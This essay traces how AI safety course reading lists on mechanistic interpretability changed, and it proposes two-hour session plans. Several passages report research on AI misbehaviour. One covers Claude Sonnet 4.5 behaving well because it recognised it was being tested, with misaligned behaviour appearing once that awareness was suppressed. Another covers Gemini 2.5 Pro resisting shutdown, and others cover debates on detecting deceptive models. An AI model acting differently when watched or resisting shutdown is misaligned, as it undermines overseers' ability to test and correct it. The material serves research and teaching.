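Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first built networks with misleading visualizations. They took two units from the last layer of InceptionV1, one that responds to feathers (*F*) and one that responds to donuts (*D*). They then trained a classifier *E* to output 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualization. With a large constant *k*, the new unit *A* works like this:

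*A* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*) + ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *A* equals *F*. During feature visualization, *E* is 0, so *A* equals *D*. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. Shuffling the visualizations of the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy on a standard set of photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second trick needs no classifier. Feature visualization usually produces much higher activations than photographs do, so this trick adds units that switch on only at those levels. In one layer of another image classifier, ResNet-50, all 512 units then had almost the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

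Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network, which Geirhos and colleagues concede may rarely happen. Their next test used an ordinary InceptionV1. They asked whether the visualization of a last-layer unit, such as the one for cats, activates the same neurons on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were and rescaled the result:

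(*s*(visualization, same class) − *s*(different classes)) / (*s*(same class) − *s*(different classes))

Here *s* is a rank correlation. The first term compares the visualization with photographs of its own class, and the others compare photographs with each other. A score of 1 means that the network processes a cat visualization like a cat photograph, and 0 means that it processes the visualization no more like a cat photograph than it does a photograph of a pizza. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

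Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images produce a unit's lowest and highest outputs does not, in general, help guarantee accurate predictions for other images. Suppose the output ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who always guesses 0.5 for a new image can't be wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two extreme images guarantees a smaller error, because another network could have the same extremes and behave quite differently on everything else. A smaller error could be guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

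The researchers still recommend visualization for forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and only in combination with other evidence. Their test on the ordinary network covered only last-layer units, whereas the Distill articles are mostly about neurons in earlier layers. *Zoom In* also supported its visualizations of curve detectors with several other kinds of evidence, which is much of what the researchers recommend.

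An older problem is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, explains that this made single neurons a poor unit of analysis. The review cites *Feature Visualization*, among other works, for the discovery, and *Zoom In* discusses the problem at length. The problem was already well known when Ngo assigned both articles, so it is unlikely to explain the change in 2023.

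*Don't trust your eyes* may have influenced BlueDot, but there is no direct evidence that it did. BlueDot also demoted the chess paper and dropped *Interpretable Bases* between Ngo's late 2022 list and its own 2023 page, though the study criticises neither. BlueDot didn't add the study to the unit, and all the optional readings on the 2023 page had been on Ngo's earlier list.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

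Confidence in sparse autoencoders lasted longer. In his July 2024 talk *Mechanistic Interpretability: A Whirlwind Tour*, Nanda said that they were his team's focus and that he felt "pretty optimistic" about them, but he also asked for better evidence that they were useful in real tasks.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a Google DeepMind team reports that it had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. The team also regretted measuring progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations, since nobody knew how small the error had to be for the autoencoder to be useful.

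Another test was detecting harmful requests. In a summary of his 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that linear probes identified such requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the wording had got past the model's usual refusals. The probes did better than sparse autoencoders, although the summary gives no figure for the autoencoders. Autoencoders also took more resources. Those that Nanda's team trained for the Gemma 2 models required 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as GPT-3.

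One technical problem comes from the penalty that keeps most features at zero. If a feature for "elephant" is already active, activating a separate feature for "starts with E" adds little information and increases the penalty. The autoencoder may therefore learn a feature for words that start with E except "elephant", which is a strange concept. According to Wiblin's summary, researchers can fix this with effort.

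Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Anthropic ran an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Wiblin attributes the winning teams' success to sparse autoencoders. Amodei reports only that several teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. Google DeepMind concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for unexpected discoveries, but that researchers who already know what to look for should build a dataset for it.

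These doubts came too late to explain why BlueDot demoted *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, but Carnegie Mellon's group was already using the opening texts of BlueDot's revised list that month. BlueDot had also replaced the papers with a post that explains sparse autoencoders, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had lost faith in them. The doubts may have contributed to BlueDot's later decision to make that post optional too.

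Articles sometimes stay on reading lists even after well-known criticism. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* was still core reading in three university courses in spring 2026, despite Nanda's criticism of its editing method.

### From reverse engineering to practical checks

If a new aim drove the removals, we would expect articles on reverse-engineering neural networks to disappear from the lists from about 2025, whatever kind of model they studied, and readings on probes, monitoring and audits to replace them.

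Nanda stated the older aim well in a July 2024 talk. He described a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The model turned each number into a rotation around a circle. Two rotations in a row add their angles, and going past a full turn subtracts 113. The model did much worse when Nanda removed the parts this explanation relied on, and slightly better when he removed everything else. He hoped that such methods would eventually help people tell a model that shares their goals from one that is only waiting for a chance to act against them.

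Amodei's April 2025 essay is the most ambitious defence of this hope. He wants a checkup for AI models, like an MRI scan, that would probably find tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He thinks testing behaviour isn't enough because a deceptive model would try to pass the tests. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He acknowledged that much was missing, since Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

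In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejected his earlier view that interpretability offers a reliable way to catch a deceptive AI because the AI can easily fake its behaviour but not its internal processes. He replied that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a higher standard than interpretability, which has equally serious problems. Interpretability tools make errors, and he pointed out that researchers have no ground truth to check them against. It is also extremely hard to prove that deception is absent, because a researcher who finds no sign of it may have missed it.

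Nanda first presented the post as a reply to Amodei, then added a correction because Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. They still disagree about how reliable interpretability can become. Nanda doubts that any method will give highly reliable protection against an AI far more intelligent than people, unless other AI systems make the breakthroughs. For less powerful systems, he recommends combining imperfect methods, including interpretability, reading a model's written reasoning, and questioning several copies of the model separately to look for inconsistencies.

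One commenter on the post defended interpretability by pointing out that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, researchers can only tell them apart with evidence from inside the models. This is a good reason to look inside, but it doesn't show that researchers would recognise the danger. Another commenter argued that researchers only need a way to tell whether deception is increasing or decreasing from one generation of models to the next, not a complete inventory of a model's features. That is a much easier target, although the commenter conceded that it rests on further assumptions.

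AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that explaining a large network from its smallest parts is as hopeless as forecasting the weather by tracking every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. An explanation that short leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

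The AI Frontiers essay supports this with a list of disappointments, including feature visualization, sparse autoencoders, and a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The DeepMind researchers spent months finding components that seemed responsible for one task, but these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The essay instead recommends representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to detect or change a model's traits.

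The point about size is convincing against the hope of explaining a whole model, but weaker against explanations of single behaviours, since an induction head takes only a few lines to describe. Rare cases are a problem for both. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply to such doubts in principle, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that an explanation can fit a model in a well-defined sense. Even if they are right, finding such explanations in a very large model could take more resources than anyone is willing to commit.

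By the end of 2025 Nanda's team had changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. Researchers should instead choose a safety problem, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because it recognised the tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by changing the model's activations *h*:

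*h′* = *h* − *αv*

The direction *v* represents awareness of being in a test, and *α* sets the strength of the change. With this change, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best version of *v* came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

The result contradicts the AI Frontiers essay's claim that interpretability has had almost no returns. But it also supports the essay's advice, because the method was much closer to representation engineering than to reverse engineering.

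Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning instead of examining its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in an experiment, the team read its reasoning and found confusion about whether it should finish its task first. The model always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

Not everyone accepted the new approach. *A Pragmatic Vision* reports that Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide during research. His project began with curiosity about what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes basic research as slow work that may prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance, and objects to judging interpretability by a chosen practical measure. Google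 DeepMind considered reverse engineering one bet among several and didn't ask anyone to abandon it.

The 2026 lists match the new aim closely. The applied part of BlueDot's unit covers probes, monitoring and audits. Two of the four core items in the introductory part come from this debate: *The Misguided Quest* and an interview with Nanda that is probably Wiblin's. MIT's session appears to start with Amodei's essay and end with Nanda's post. These texts are also easier to read than research papers, so length could explain part of the change. But when BlueDot demoted the papers on superposition, it kept a core text on that subject. By 2026 it had made that text optional too, which suggests the organisers no longer considered the subject essential.

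The new aim can't explain the 2023 removals, because Nanda was still teaching reverse engineering in July 2024, but it may have influenced the revision that followed. BlueDot then added *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which claims that anything people want to do with interpretability could probably be done better without it. The course therefore included doubts about the purpose of the research before Nanda's team changed direction.

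An organiser can accept the pragmatic approach and still keep older articles. The group at UC Berkeley assigned Nanda's essays on that approach alongside *Zoom In* and two of Anthropic's papers. It had fifteen weeks for interpretability, whereas a fellowship with a single session has to choose between the older and newer readings.

### A change of curator

A new curator may remove an article simply because they prefer something else. Such removals are likely to come in groups when someone takes over a list and to affect articles with little in common.

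The three readings that BlueDot moved out of the core in 2023 had little in common, as they covered images, neural networks in general and chess. Ngo had compiled the previous list, but the 2023 page credits him only with the original design.

None of the five causes explains why BlueDot dropped *Interpretable Bases*. It was short, easy to read and not tied to image models. Perhaps BlueDot thought *Toy Models*, which became core reading at about the same time, covered the same material in more depth. Or perhaps a new curator didn't find the essay useful. Harvard's explainability course still assigned it that year.

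It is just as hard to tell whether the later changes were due to a change of curator. By 2024 Jones was writing BlueDot's reviews of its curriculum, but the reviews don't show who chose the interpretability readings. In 2026 BlueDot replaced the whole course.

Nanda dropped *Zoom In*, *Feature Visualization* and *Interpretable Bases* between his 2022 and 2024 lists, so an article can leave a list even when the curator stays the same. But BlueDot kept *Zoom In* as core reading while Nanda dropped it, and the two instructors at Northeastern chose no article in common in the same term. Changes in the field can't explain these differences, since the curators could all read the same research. Curators' preferences and audiences vary enough to account for almost any single removal.

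An article's removal is better evidence of a change in the field when several curators drop it independently. Toronto's list is a near copy of BlueDot's, so the omissions from it reflect BlueDot's decisions and don't count as a second case.

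## Putting the readings in order

Organisers who keep an article still have to decide what participants read before it. Ngo put *Zoom In* near the start of his interpretability week in late 2022, while BlueDot's fast track put it last. The lists follow four main sequences, though some courses combine two of them. The articles form two chains, one about superposition and one about attention, and a session is long enough for only one chain.

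### Four sequences

Publication order runs from image models to language models, as most of Ngo's week did. Participants start with features they can see, such as curves and dogs' heads, and later texts take up problems that earlier ones left open. This order requires participants to apply these ideas to language models without help. *Zoom In* does not cover transformers, and in *A Mathematical Framework* Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models. In a trained image classifier, the weights between two neurons are the same for every image, whereas in a transformer, how much information passes from one word to another depends on the words. Organisers who use publication order should explain this difference before the first text on language models.

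BlueDot's last Alignment course started with an overview and then assigned an original article. Participants meet the vocabulary in plain language first, but this order depends on them examining the evidence after they have been told the result. A person can finish an overview knowing that curve detectors exist but not how researchers ruled out other explanations. An overview can also make the terms seem more settled than they are. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three working definitions of a feature and warns against committing to one too early.

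MIT's 2026 session comes closest to the third sequence, in which participants read recent findings about large models and treat the older articles as background. Participants may use these models themselves, but they are expected to accept a diagram full of labelled features without an explanation of where the labels come from or why researchers don't simply label neurons.

The fourth sequence starts with the safety purpose, as the adapted 2021 list did and MIT's session apparently does. This suits people who joined a course because they worry about advanced AI. It doesn't settle whether the methods can fulfill the hopes described in the opening text.

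The strategy section of *Toy Models* shows why a purpose-first session still needs some technical terms. Elhage and colleagues want grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive people, and they think a complete list of its features would help. They add that checking the list for a deception feature would be the wrong test, because a model that represents the world has to represent deception too. They think it would be more useful to find that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Readers need to know what features and circuits are to follow this argument.

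### The superposition chain

*Zoom In* requires the least prior knowledge. A reader needs to know what neurons, layers and weights are and what ReLU does. Olah and colleagues explain most other terms in the text or in a glossary.

The mathematics in *Toy Models* doesn't depend on *Zoom In*. In the experiments, each input is a list of randomly generated numbers, and each number is a feature by definition. This setup can show how a network stores features, but not that real networks have any. *Zoom In* provides some evidence that they do, including curve detectors and a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A student who skips it may follow every equation in *Toy Models* without seeing why anyone would study how networks store features.

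*Toy Models* also requires some understanding of why ReLU matters, because the version of the network without it never stores more features than it has dimensions. A good test of this is the exercise in the introductory week of Ngo's course about what would happen to a deep network without its nonlinear steps. Its layers would collapse into a single linear function.

*Towards Monosemanticity* depends more heavily on the readings before it. In it, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe their task as trying to "invert a very rectangular matrix", which they say is possible only because the answer is sparse. Readers need to know about superposition to understand why the matrix is rectangular, and about sparsity to see how anyone could invert it.

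The example of three features in two neurons makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose the features have these directions:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), *d*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A researcher observes the activations (1, 0) and wants to know how strong each feature was. Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 fit, because *d*₁ is exactly (1, 0). But 2, 1 and 1 also fit:

2*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ = (2 − 1/2 − 1/2, √3/2 − √3/2) = (1, 0)

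The values 3, 2 and 2 also fit, as do infinitely many other combinations, because two observed numbers can't determine three unknown ones. But if features are rarely active, the first answer is much more plausible because it needs only one active feature. Bricken and colleagues faced the same problem with 512 neurons and, in the run they studied most closely, 4,096 features. They also had to learn the features' directions, which are given in this example.

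*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an independent paper, derives the method from the same two ideas. Superposition benefits a network only if its features are sparse enough, and this sparsity gives researchers a way to find the features. Since two groups reasoned this way, an organiser can treat superposition as a prerequisite for sparse autoencoders, whichever paper is on the list.

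*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses superposition to explain why an attribution graph shows learned features rather than neurons, and to help explain why each graph covers only one prompt. When a later layer reads one feature, it also picks up some of any other feature that interferes with the first, even if the network has no use for that connection. These accidental connections are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding these weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. They regard the weights as a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general rather than for a single example.

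A newcomer can follow the *Biology* example about Dallas and Austin after a short explanation of features. To judge its graph, they also need to know how researchers found, labelled and tested those features.

### The attention chain

Bricken and colleagues point out that *A Mathematical Framework* could analyse a one-layer model without dealing with superposition because the model had only attention heads. They had to deal with it once they added a layer of ordinary neurons. Readers therefore don't need the algebra of attention to follow *Toy Models* or *Towards Monosemanticity*, and they can read *A Mathematical Framework* before *Toy Models*.

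It requires arithmetic that *Zoom In* never uses. A reader has to multiply matrices and turn attention scores into shares with a function called softmax. Suppose a head gives three words the scores ln 6, ln 3 and 0. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, which gives 6, 3 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 10. The head gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to the three words and uses these shares as weights to average the information it takes from them.

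The paper's main technique is to expand a product into a sum. Let *E* turn words into lists of numbers, *H* be what the attention heads add to those lists, and *U* turn the result into scores for the next word. A one-layer model is then

*U*(*I* + *H*)*E* = *UE* + *UHE*

where *I* leaves a list unchanged. The term *UE* predicts the next word from the current one alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The term *UHE* contains everything the heads contribute from earlier words. However, *H* isn't a fixed matrix, because the attention shares depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model. They record the shares in the first and hold them fixed in the second, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. A reader who doesn't know about softmax won't see why this step is needed.

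Explaining a mistake that one-layer models make is a good test of whether participants have understood attention. A head that helps a model complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. When the head attends to "keep" from "in" or "at", what it copies depends only on "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely in either case.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* builds on the two-layer part of *A Mathematical Framework*. Participants need to understand how a second-layer head can use information that a first-layer head has moved forward by one word. They also need to know what training loss is, since part of the evidence is an abrupt improvement during training. They could probably skip most of the algebra if they have already found an induction head in code.

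Publication order satisfies all of these dependencies, but it puts the two attention papers between *Zoom In* and *Toy Models*. A group that reads everything in that order sets superposition aside for two long papers before returning to it. Finishing one chain before starting the other avoids this interruption.

### What participants found hard

Nanda makes the most explicit complaint about difficulty. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he calls the paper, which he coauthored, "very long and dense and at times confusing", although he also considers it the coolest he has worked on. His recording of himself reading and explaining it lasts three hours. Ngo had estimated 90 minutes for the paper, so a newcomer may well need more time than Ngo's list suggests.

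Opinions differ on when to use videos. The forum post *Transformer Circuits* recommends engaging with the paper through the videos Anthropic published with it. Nanda made a separate video tutorial. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, he passes on advice to watch it after reading the paper.

*Zoom In* got a warmer response in the March 2023 *AGISF* notes. The participant had spent the previous summer looking at one InceptionV1 neuron and wrote that it finally made sense, but still confused superposition with the layout of the car detector. Enthusiasm and prior exposure are therefore poor evidence that someone has understood superposition, which the later readings depend on.

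Feng's notes on *Toy Models* show a subtler difficulty. He describes the matrix *WᵀW*, which appears in many of the paper's diagrams, as "some sort of identity mapping". It is exactly the identity only if every feature has its own dimension. With three features in two neurons, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else, and the −1/2 entries are the interference that the paper is about. Feng still summarized the overall result correctly.

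In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer credits the interpretability unit of BlueDot's newer course with changing what they work on. The engineer also found that discussing the material with around eight other participants helped them remember it better than reading alone. The account doesn't name any articles, so it supports keeping time for discussion but doesn't help in choosing which texts to assign.

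None of this feedback compares how much people learn from different reading orders, and neither do the course retrospectives from Harvard, BlueDot and ARENA. An organiser with several groups could run a small test by randomly assigning people to groups, giving each group the same texts in a different order, and asking everyone the same questions at the end. For now, the arguments for any order are based mostly on what each article requires readers to know already.

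### Two hours without machine learning training

The following session is for people who have never studied neural networks. Everyone reads during the meeting, as at Harvard, so the 120 minutes include reading and discussion.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 5 | The facilitator explains why safety researchers want to look inside a model |
| 20 | *But what is a neural network?*, a video by 3Blue1Brown |
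| 5 | Questions about neurons and weights |
| 30 | *Zoom In*, from the beginning to the end of "Claim 2: Circuits" |
| 15 | Discussion of the dog and car circuits |
| 25 | *Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* |
| 20 | Discussion of feature labels and what they could show about safety |

The session combines a short statement of purpose with the superposition chain. The first five minutes can cover the argument about deception from *Toy Models* and a one-sentence definition of a feature and a circuit.

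Ngo lists the video at 20 minutes in his introductory week. It belongs in the session because *Zoom In* doesn't explain what a neuron or a weight is. If participants watch it beforehand, the extra time should go to discussion.

The 30-minute figure for *Zoom In* comes from Carnegie Mellon's group, which apparently assigned the whole article. Stopping after "Claim 2" leaves out the sections on whether different networks form similar circuits and on interpretability as a natural science. Both sections are interesting, but nothing later in the session depends on them, and slower readers need the time.

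The dog circuit is a good subject for the first discussion because people can explain it without equations. Olah and colleagues found that the network handles heads facing left and heads facing right along separate paths over several layers. Each path inhibits the other, and then both feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. If participants can explain this, they understand what positive and negative weights do. They can then move on to the car feature and its spread across dog neurons.

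Scott Alexander's post, which Carnegie Mellon lists at 25 minutes, takes readers from superposition to sparse autoencoders without the mathematics of the original papers. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, also aimed at general readers, is a possible substitute. It explains that researchers can record, silence or stimulate any neuron in a network, but that a single neuron still means different things in different contexts. None of the lists gives a reading time for it, so it is safer as an extra for people who finish early.

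*Feature Visualization* would take another 20 minutes. This session needs only its basic idea, that the strange pictures in *Zoom In* show what activates a neuron, and the facilitator can explain that in a minute. *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* require too much mathematics for this group. *A Mathematical Framework* and *Induction Heads* would need an introduction to attention, and there is no time for one. *Biology* is also left out, but the facilitator can show the Dallas graph during the last discussion and ask what people would want to check before believing its labels.

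### Two hours for students who program

The second session is for students who can multiply matrices and have trained a small network. All they need to know about a transformer is that it contains layers of ordinary neurons.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 5 | *Zoom In*, only "Polysemantic Neurons" and "Circuit 3: Cars in Superposition" |
| 30 | *Toy Models of Superposition*, sections 1 and 2 |
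| 10 | Calculate *WᵀW* by hand for three features in two neurons |
| 25 | Train the toy network with different levels of sparsity |
| 30 | *Towards Monosemanticity*, the introduction and "Problem Setup" |
| 20 | Discussion |

The two passages from *Zoom In* take only a few minutes to read, though no course lists a time for this excerpt. They give students a real example before the artificial ones. Students skip the detailed evidence about curve detectors, which they can read later.

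In half an hour, students can more realistically read the two sections of *Toy Models* that Nanda recommends than the three listed in the anonymous *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum*. They can read the section on strategy afterwards if they want the full safety argument.

Doing the calculation by hand helps students avoid the interpretation of *WᵀW* in Feng's notes. Students then use the notebook that Elhage and colleagues published to train a network that compresses five features into two dimensions. Before they run it, they should write down how many features they expect the network to store. It stores two when the features are always present and more as they become rarer. Without ReLU, it should store two at any level of sparsity, and a student who predicted this has understood the reading.

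The 30 minutes for *Towards Monosemanticity* come from the same curriculum, but here students stop at the end of "Problem Setup", which explains why the autoencoder needs more features than neurons. They don't reach the detailed evidence that the features are meaningful, so the facilitator should tell them that the excerpt explains the method but doesn't show how well it works.

The discussion can start with a puzzle from the same excerpt about whether a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is

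(3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. *Zoom In* raised the hope of training networks without such neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried making activations sparse but concluded that this wouldn't work for language models, which is partly why they decomposed a trained model instead. Students can solve the puzzle in a few minutes, and it helps explain this choice of method.

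*A Mathematical Framework* is missing because it could fill the session by itself and belongs to the other chain. It goes better with the induction-head exercise, in a separate meeting for students who have already built a transformer. A student club at Purdue University followed a different plan over two meetings in February 2024. *Introducing Mechanistic Interpretability* (Setpal, 2024) covers background, then transformer circuits, then *Towards Monosemanticity*. The plan keeps to language models throughout, but *Toy Models* isn't one of its main topics, so a group that copies it should add a short explanation of superposition before *Towards Monosemanticity*.

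### Signs that a sequence has failed

Each sequence tends to leave a different gap, so a facilitator can choose a question that would reveal it.

| Sequence | Sign of failure | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication order | People describe a language model as if it were an image classifier | What decides how much one word affects another? | Attention shares, which depend on the text, and what the head copies |
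| Overview first | People repeat conclusions but can't give evidence | How could you find out that a "curve detector" detects something else? | Rotate the image, try artificial curves, or rebuild the neuron by hand |
| Recent findings first | People treat feature labels as facts | Where did the "Texas" feature come from, and who named it? | Researchers learned it from activations, labelled it and tested it by intervening |
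| Safety purpose first | People talk about detecting deception but not about how | A model has a feature for deception. Is it deceptive? | Not necessarily, since it may only represent the concept. Check which circuits use it |

A question about superposition is useful in any sequence that includes *Zoom In*: "Where is the car feature in superposition, and why can the network still use it?" A good answer mentions the dog neurons and how rarely cars and dogs appear together. Anyone who answers with windows above wheels has made the same mistake as the participant in 2023 and isn't ready for sparse autoencoders.

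Participants should write their answers down before anyone speaks. Otherwise one confident person may answer for the whole group, and the facilitator won't find out what the others have missed.
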